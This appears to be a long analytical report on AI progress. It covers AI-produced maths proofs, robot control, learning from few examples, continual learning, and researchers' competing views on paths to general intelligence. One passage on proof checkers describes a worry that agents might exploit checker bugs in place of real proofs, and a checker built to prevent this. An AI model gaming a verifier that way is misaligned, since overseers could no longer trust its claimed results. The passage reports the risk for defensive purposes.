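In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a precise claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. An October result from OpenAI had already ruled out a quarter of the region where the zeros of the zeta function, which control the spread of the primes, might have been. The new proof shows that they all lie on the line down the middle of that region.

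### What is known about how the systems worked

OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000, so the success rate was roughly 9%. Each result took about three hours of computation on average, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. If the failed problems cost as much as the solved ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The exception was the zero-free region for the zeta function, which did not come from the standard procedure.

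Only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried, so for most of them outsiders cannot tell how many approaches the model explored or how it selected which to drop.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and that he steered Claude towards the right counterpart of that setting. By his account, Claude then made dozens of surprising contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

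Some of the results look like recognition followed by long deliberation. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from another field. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that had applied it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". The trick was already in the literature, but recognising that it applied to these two problems and carrying it through were new, and probably needed both broad pretraining and long deliberation.

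### How much depends on checking

The Riemann proof is a library of 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour, eight hours a day, every weekday, would need more than eight years to finish it. Dozens of people and several programs checked it in about a day.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks on the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. The new code compiled without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step.

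Proof checkers also need scrutiny. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in them during 2026, and that some people began to worry that agents might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

Models can evidently write long arguments that are mostly right without a formal check on each one. By October 10, 42% of OpenAI's results had complete Lean proofs. Across the whole release, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. This skill may still depend heavily on training on problems with checkable answers.

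Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". The other evidence fits this view fairly well. ARC-AGI-3 games show clearly whether a level is complete, while METR found models much weaker at designing useful tests of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. People chose the 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model attempted, and no program can check whether a question is worth asking. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to aim its next test, ARC-AGI-4, at tasks that require new ideas.

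### Acting in the physical world

A robot that has started to drop a glass can't wait three hours for an answer, as a mathematician can. If its hand moves at one metre per second and it gets 200 new commands a second, the hand travels 5 millimetres between commands. With 8 commands a second, it travels 12.5 centimetres. If the robot reasoned for ten seconds while its hand kept moving, the hand would travel ten metres.

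Robot designers therefore split the work between two networks. In Helix, which the company Figure introduced in 2025, a network with 7 billion parameters processes the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a list of numbers summarizing both to a network with 80 million parameters, which combines them with the latest camera images and sets the robot's movements 200 times a second. The small network can correct the reach by itself if a cup slides a little, but the large one has to supply a new goal if the cup is gone.

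Figure calls the large network in Helix "System 2" and the small one "System 1", but both do a fixed amount of computation at each step. By this report's definition for machines, both are fast systems, though they run at different speeds.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, adds real deliberation. One model reasons about the task in words, looks things up if necessary and breaks the job into steps. Another turns each step into movement, and can write a short plan first. DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model had already reduced some of the effect of slow responses. It took about a quarter of a second to respond, but sent movements in batches, so the robot could still adjust its position 50 times a second. The last movements in each batch relied on slightly old information.

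DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. That is impressive for a general-purpose system, but a production line is among the more predictable places a robot could work, and a robot that fails once in 25 attempts still needs someone nearby.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Sampling error alone makes its true success rate uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The same model scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory features on, so it seems to find working out the rules of an unfamiliar world easier than controlling a body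 in one.

Training in more places helps robots cope with new ones. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on household chores in homes it had not seen. After training in about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes. This kind of problem suits fast learning because, although homes differ, a large enough sample of them covers most of what a kitchen can contain.

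### Learning from few examples

Within a single game, the best models now learn from less experience than most people need, but they start with a vast amount of earlier experience. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, several hundred thousand times as many. Under Chollet's definition, that earlier experience counts against the models.

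Some researchers use ARC to study learning without such a head start. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model, which was trained on no text, solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public test puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

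Programs can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide its search for the simplest set of rules that accounts for a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone.

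These small systems show that a model can learn from a few examples without enormous pretraining or long written reasoning. But they work only on coloured grids, and Vakde notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test also appears in its training puzzles. Combining the breadth of the large models with the small ones' ability to learn from little data remains an unsolved problem.

### Keeping what was learned

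A person who masters a game is better at it the next day, but playing a game doesn't change a language model's parameters, however long it reasons or however much text it was trained on.

Notes are the usual substitute. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, so they can continue after older material has dropped out of the model's input. An agent can use a new note immediately, and a person can read and correct it. But the agent has to find the right note and work through it each time. Notes do not give a model the fluency that people gain when they have practiced enough to stop needing instructions.

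Fluency would require changing the parameters, and because a network stores all its knowledge in the same parameters, learning new things can damage what it already knows. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. With a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters, it fell by 71%. With their own method, which updates only the few memory slots that the new facts use most, it fell by 11% for the same amount of new learning.

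A model can also write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to rewrite a passage as study material and then update its parameters on that material. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages in sequence, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

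The type of training also affects how well a model keeps its old skills. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts damaged those skills less than training on supplied answers did, even when both taught the new task equally well. Learning from its own attempts keeps the model's behavior closer to what it was before.

The commercial code editor Cursor already learns continually from use, and it relies on fast predictions. It suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. In 2025 the company was using this feedback to train and release new versions of its model several times a day. One version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

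Cursor had more than 400 million requests a day to learn from, all involving the same narrow skill and nearly all followed by immediate feedback. By contrast, a new employee may learn how one client wants an invoice laid out from a single correction, and will still remember it a year later. A model can store that lesson in a file, but tests so far have not shown that updating a model's parameters can teach it thousands of such lessons, one at a time, without making it forget earlier ones.

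## Is fast learning a stepping stone to general intelligence?

The phrase "stepping stone" can mean at least three things here, and someone can accept one of them while denying the others.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| General intelligence needs fast learned judgment as a component | A system without any that matches today's models across a wide range of tasks |
| Fast systems pay for later progress and help to guide it | Major advances from laboratories that had neither the money nor the data |
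| Fast learning is enough by itself if developers scale it up | Problems that ever larger single-pass models keep failing while smaller models that deliberate succeed |

### Reasoning without learned judgment

Researchers spent about three decades trying to build general intelligence mainly from explicit reasoning. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules, and a program combines them step by step. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer who criticised the approach, trace it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. By 1955 Newell and Simon had concluded that strings of bits could stand for anything in the world and rules relating these symbols would let a program infer new facts.

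The approach had several successes. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. In the 1970s a program called MYCIN recommended antibiotics using several hundred hand-written rules. Judges who did not know the source of each recommendation accepted 65% of MYCIN's and 62.5% of those from the best of five Stanford specialists. XCON, which chose compatible parts for computer orders, saved its owner an estimated $25–40 million a year by the mid-1980s.

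Search was one obstacle. If a program can take any of 10 steps at each point in a proof, there are 10 billion possible sequences of 10 steps. A computer that checks a billion a second gets through them in 10 seconds, but sequences of 20 steps would take it about 3,000 years. If a learned guide narrows each choice to two steps, a 20-step search has about a million sequences and takes a thousandth of a second. The guide has to be accurate, though, because if the right step is among its two choices 95% of the time, the narrowed search includes a given 20-step proof only 36% of the time.

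IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second and judging them with a hand-written formula. Stockfish also judged positions with such a formula alone until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network that made the program clearly stronger. They later removed the formula.

Programmers also could not write down enough knowledge by hand. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that a machine could not translate "The box was in the pen" without knowing roughly how big boxes and pens are, because "pen" can also mean a child's playpen. A programmer could add that fact, but there are endless others like it. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write them down. By 2017, after more than 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc had about 24.5 million statements but still lacked the broad common sense Lenat had hoped for.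 Language models now handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's, although no one listed the facts for them.

This record weakens the claim that explicit reasoning comes first, at least where nobody can write down the rules. Where people can write them down, reasoning has sometimes come first. In expert iteration, the initial Hex search ran without a neural network to guide it and produced the examples that trained one. With language models, pattern learning came first, because reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts needs a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds.

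The same history supports the claim that general intelligence needs fast learned judgment but cannot prove it, since Cyc's failure rules out only one alternative. The requirement is also easy to meet, because any system with a neural network runs forward passes, and most of the designs that critics of language models propose include one. A stronger claim would be that the judgment has to come from pretraining on an enormous amount of data. The best evidence against that claim is the tiny models that solve Sudoku or ARC puzzles after training on very little data, although each works on only a narrow kind of problem.

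### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, building on Bar-Hillel, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that a limited early success is the first step on a path to the goal. Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Some pioneers of symbolic AI reasoned this way. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was more cautious. In *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), he recalled that giving programs common sense had seemed hard when he proposed it in 1958, so he had always expected AI to be a difficult scientific problem.

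Dreyfus also made some bad predictions. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. Dreyfus's judgment of symbolic AI held up better. In a new edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) could call the book "a view of a bygone period of history".

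Defenders of fast learning can reply that later deliberative systems contain the earlier fast ones. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by continuing to train a pretrained model, and AlphaGo Zero's search runs its fast network on every new position it reaches. Fast learning was therefore a step toward today's deliberative systems.

That path could still end short of general intelligence. Symbolic AI also built on its earlier work, and the field still stalled. XCON's rules, for example, were written in a language that descended from Newell and Simon's models of human problem solving. A better sign than reuse is whether each extension gets harder. XCON's engineers had to keep revising thousands of rules as the company's products changed, so the upkeep grew with the system. Pretraining has mostly avoided this problem, since one run improves a model at translation, programming and medicine together. Progress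 looks hardest in learning on the job, where updating a model's parameters still tends to damage what it already knows.

### Money, data and what they guide

Fast systems helped pay for deliberative ones. Researchers working on translation at Google invented the transformer in 2017, when the company earned most of its money from ads ranked by fast predictions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a model that answered directly, almost two years before releasing its first reasoning model. But investors supplied much of the money. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion.

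Some laboratories now raise large sums without a product to sell. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts its funding at more than $7 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, raised $1.1 billion for a new company in April 2026, Europe's largest-ever seed investment.

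Sutskever defended this approach in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He argued that companies with products use much of their computing power to serve customers and devote much of their research to product features, so SSI's disadvantage is smaller than it looks. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total.

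If one of these companies makes the next big advance, that will be good evidence that the advance didn't require earnings from fast systems. But investors might not have offered such large sums if chatbots had not shown that AI could make money.

Commercial success can also steer research badly. Sutskever says scaling up pretraining was such a safe investment that it "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving the industry with more companies than ideas. The data from a fast product may also be a poor guide. An advertising network gets constant feedback on clicks, which is little help in learning to prove theorems. Coding agents collect more useful feedback from long tasks with tests, but they deliberate, so they are not purely fast systems. The claim that fast systems fund and guide progress is therefore strongest for general pretrained models and weak for specialised predictors.

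TypeSafe AI, which makes the decision model Jev, writes in *Composable AI* that it is "not racing towards the ever-moving goalposts of 'AGI'". Its goal is an economic revolution, which it prefers to define as annual growth in global total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) that reaches 3% within five years and stays there for ten. If Jev helped to bring that about, TypeSafe would have proved its commercial case, but it would not have shown that single-pass models lead to AGI, and the company doesn't claim that they do.

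### Scaling up fast learning alone

The claim that fast learning alone is enough has the least support. If the standard conjecture about TC0 is right, no fixed network can solve problems like card tracking at every length in a single pass. Results from real models also suggest that adding deliberation helps. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining effort than o3 and predicted OpenAI's code better, but it scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

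The best evidence on the other side is how much models can now do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has an estimated time horizon of 31 minutes on maths problems. At the older rate of one doubling every nine months, a single-pass model would need nearly five more years to reach 40 hours, about the length of the tasks that deliberative agents can already complete. The comparison is rough because the agents' tasks are mostly in software, and Astra's jump was much faster than the older rate.

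People could not meet the standard of answering every question at a glance either. A mathematician held to it would prove very little. Most researchers who are optimistic about fast learning expect developers to run the network many times to answer a question, as reasoning models do. The harder dispute is over whether adding written reasoning and reinforcement learning to pretrained networks is enough for general intelligence.

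### Deliberation, symbols and programs

Yoshua Bengio's 2019 talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, proposed extending neural networks to handle reasoning, planning and cause and effect, rather than replacing them. Bengio expected these tasks to push networks to discover high-level concepts like those people express in words. He also expected most facts about such concepts to involve only a few concepts at a time, which would make the facts much easier to learn. For example, a full table of probabilities for 100 yes-or-no variables has 2^100 entries. If the variables are linked by 150 relations among three variables each, 150 tables of eight entries are enough, for a total of 1,200 entries.

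Bengio suggested using soft attention, which transformers use to weight earlier tokens, to pick out the few concepts that matter at each moment. Reasoning models have since borne out his main proposal, because they are neural networks that deliberate. The strongest objection is that they learned to deliberate with ordinary transformers, written text and reinforcement learning, and did not need much of the special structure he had in mind.

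Bengio's aim has changed. In 2025 he founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop "Scientist AI", which would propose explanations for what it observes and estimate the probability that an answer is correct, without pursuing goals of its own. He now argues for this design mainly on safety grounds.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks networks need built-in symbolic machinery such as variables and explicit rules. In one of his examples from the 1990s, a network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1011, it tends to output 1010. A program with the rule "output = input" copies any number correctly.

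In his 2025 opinion piece *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus doubted that reasoning models could reach AGI. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved almost as many planning problems as the best symbolic planner, even with the names in the problems scrambled, which is some evidence against his view.

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus argued that models which write and run Python code are already hybrids of networks and symbols. He has a point, and the mathematical results of 2026 strengthen it, because they used Lean, a hand-built symbolic system. But in these hybrids the network generates the symbols and controls when they are used, which is quite different from building variables and rules into the network itself.

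François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, wants to combine intuition with a search over programs. He distinguishes abstraction by similarity, as in recognizing a face, from abstraction by exact structure, as in noticing that two pieces of code do the same thing. Deep learning is good at the first kind. Program search can find the second, but the number of possible programs quickly grows too large to try them all, so a neural network is needed to narrow the search. In January 2025, Chollet co-founded the company Ndea to work on this. In a talk released that July, he described a system that writes a new program for each task and saves the useful parts in a growing library.

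The main objection to Chollet's view is that language models have since nearly solved the first two ARC tests. When o3 broke through in December 2024, he guessed that it worked by searching for programs written in ordinary language. But if any chain of thought counts as a program, his theory rules out almost nothing. The narrower version, in which software runs and tests real code, has done well in Poetiq's system for the ARC puzzles, but that system gets its intuition from a pretrained language model.

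### World models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, regards large language models as a dead end. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. A world model learns to predict what will happen next, including what will happen if the system takes a particular action.

In LeCun's design, which he set out in 2022, one network turns the current scene into a summary s, and the same network turns the goal into a summary g. A world model P then predicts the summary that would follow a sequence of actions, and the system looks for the sequence that minimises:

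distance(P(s, a₁, …, a_k), g)

LeCun's system carries out the first action of its plan, looks at the result and plans again, a process he calls "Mode-2". He also includes a faster "Mode-1", which acts in a single pass and learns from Mode-2's plans, much as a game-playing network learns from its search. The system's predictor, P, predicts summaries instead of images because much of an image, such as the exact motion of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and does not matter. Since his system also depends on fast learned judgment, LeCun's disagreement with the developers of language models is about what a network should learn to predict.

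Meta tested a version of the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. After training on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could direct a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new laboratories, with success rates of 65–80%. But it took about 16 seconds to plan each action.

LeCun restated his case in Seoul on October 12, 2026. According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that drives itself everywhere. He granted that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most of the real world is much less predictable.

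He argued earlier that small errors on each token build up until a long answer is almost certain to fail. That argument now looks weak because reasoning models can detect and correct their mistakes.

Sutskever, in Patel, raises a good objection to the comparison with teenage drivers. Evolution may have given people most of what they need for seeing and moving, and he thinks he could recognize cars well enough to drive at five. The few hours of practice would then be only the last part of a very long training. LeCun's best evidence still comes from robotics, since GPT-6.2 Astra has mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games but is far less reliable at controlling a simulated humanoid. A system built around a world model would have to do clearly better than robots that run on language models to show that world models are the answer.

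### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly by learning from what happens when they act. Their reason, quoted in Crouse's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025), is that the knowledge models can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit".

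Half of this prediction has come true. The models behind the mathematical results of 2026 were trained on their own attempts, which is a form of experience. But they were first trained on human text, and OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026 than before, so pretraining could apparently still improve models more than Silver and Sutton expected.

Silver and Sutton face a harder problem in finding rewards, because most of life has no automatic score like winning a game of Go. They suggest using signals from the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fitter could learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and step count. Such signals are easy to collect but can be poor measures of what the person wants, as has already happened with recommendation systems that maximise listening.

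Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025) summarizes Sutton's view that language models cannot learn on the job at any scale, and that AI therefore needs a new architecture that learns continually, without a special training phase. Sutton expanded on this in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, with Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of Oak Lab.

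Their central idea is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to its current surroundings. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as bats do. People would have to work out what good data look like before making synthetic training data for it, but not if the drone learned from its own flights.

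The interviewers pointed out that self-driving companies have trained cars very effectively in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to fix the simulation whenever it failed to match the road, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. One interviewer objected that people learn to prove theorems at school. Sutton replied that school accounts for a tiny fraction of what people learn, and that nobody can show a child which muscles to move to pronounce "Paris". Sutton's reply is convincing about speech but much less so about theorems, where models that began by imitating human writing have done best.

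*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 talk by Sutton, describes an agent that invents a feature of its situation, such as a door being open, and sets itself the task of bringing it about. The agent learns a way of acting that achieves this, then learns to predict the effects of acting that way, and uses the prediction to plan. Every component keeps learning. Each weight also has its own learning rate, which the system adjusts as it goes, so settled knowledge could in principle change slowly while new knowledge changes fast. That would address the forgetting that makes continual learning difficult in today's models, but an architecture that works on small problems may not work at the scale of a language model.

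Sutton's camp and the large laboratories disagree less than the phrase "dead end" implies. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining. His only objection is that learning stops when people start to use the model. Sutton thinks prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends", and he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. On that view, a pretrained model could still be a useful starting point.

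### The limits of scaling

Sutskever helped start the era of scaling, and in the 2025 interview he said it was ending. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He expected another age of research to follow, "just with big computers". He did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalize far worse than people.

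Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. This could explain why a model that excels on difficult tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. Unlike driving, programming relies on abilities too recent for evolution to have shaped, so he suspects that people have a better way of learning than models do.

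Sutskever expects improvement from wider use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, a model that spends 1,000 steps on a hopeless approach learns nothing until it submits an answer. With a value function, it could learn to avoid that approach as soon as it looked hopeless. DeepSeek had trouble training a network to score half-finished reasoning, but Sutskever sees no reason why deep learning couldn't do it. A value function is itself a fast learned judgment, so using one would make deliberation depend more on fast learning. Sutskever also said that value functions would only speed up learning. He has ideas about the deeper problem of generalization but would not discuss them.

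Sutskever also questions whether AGI is the right goal. Humans would not qualify under the usual definition, because they lack most of the knowledge they would need and learn it on the job. He would aim for something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

Some developments in the year since count against his doubts about scaling. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast, and models solved famous open problems. But if the faster fall came from two years of accumulated research, it fits his forecast of a new age of research quite well. The evidence on his complaint about generalization is also mixed. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, but only after far more training than any person gets.

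*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a Google DeepMind essay on how AI might go beyond human level, lists scaling and new technological paradigms as separate pathways. Sutskever's company, SSI, now needs both. In July 2026 he announced a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia that would give SSI about ten times as much computing power, saying it had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia said it had invested after seeing that research, but it also sells the chips. SiliconANGLE noted that SSI had not yet released any notable models or papers. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that the company's first product might be close.
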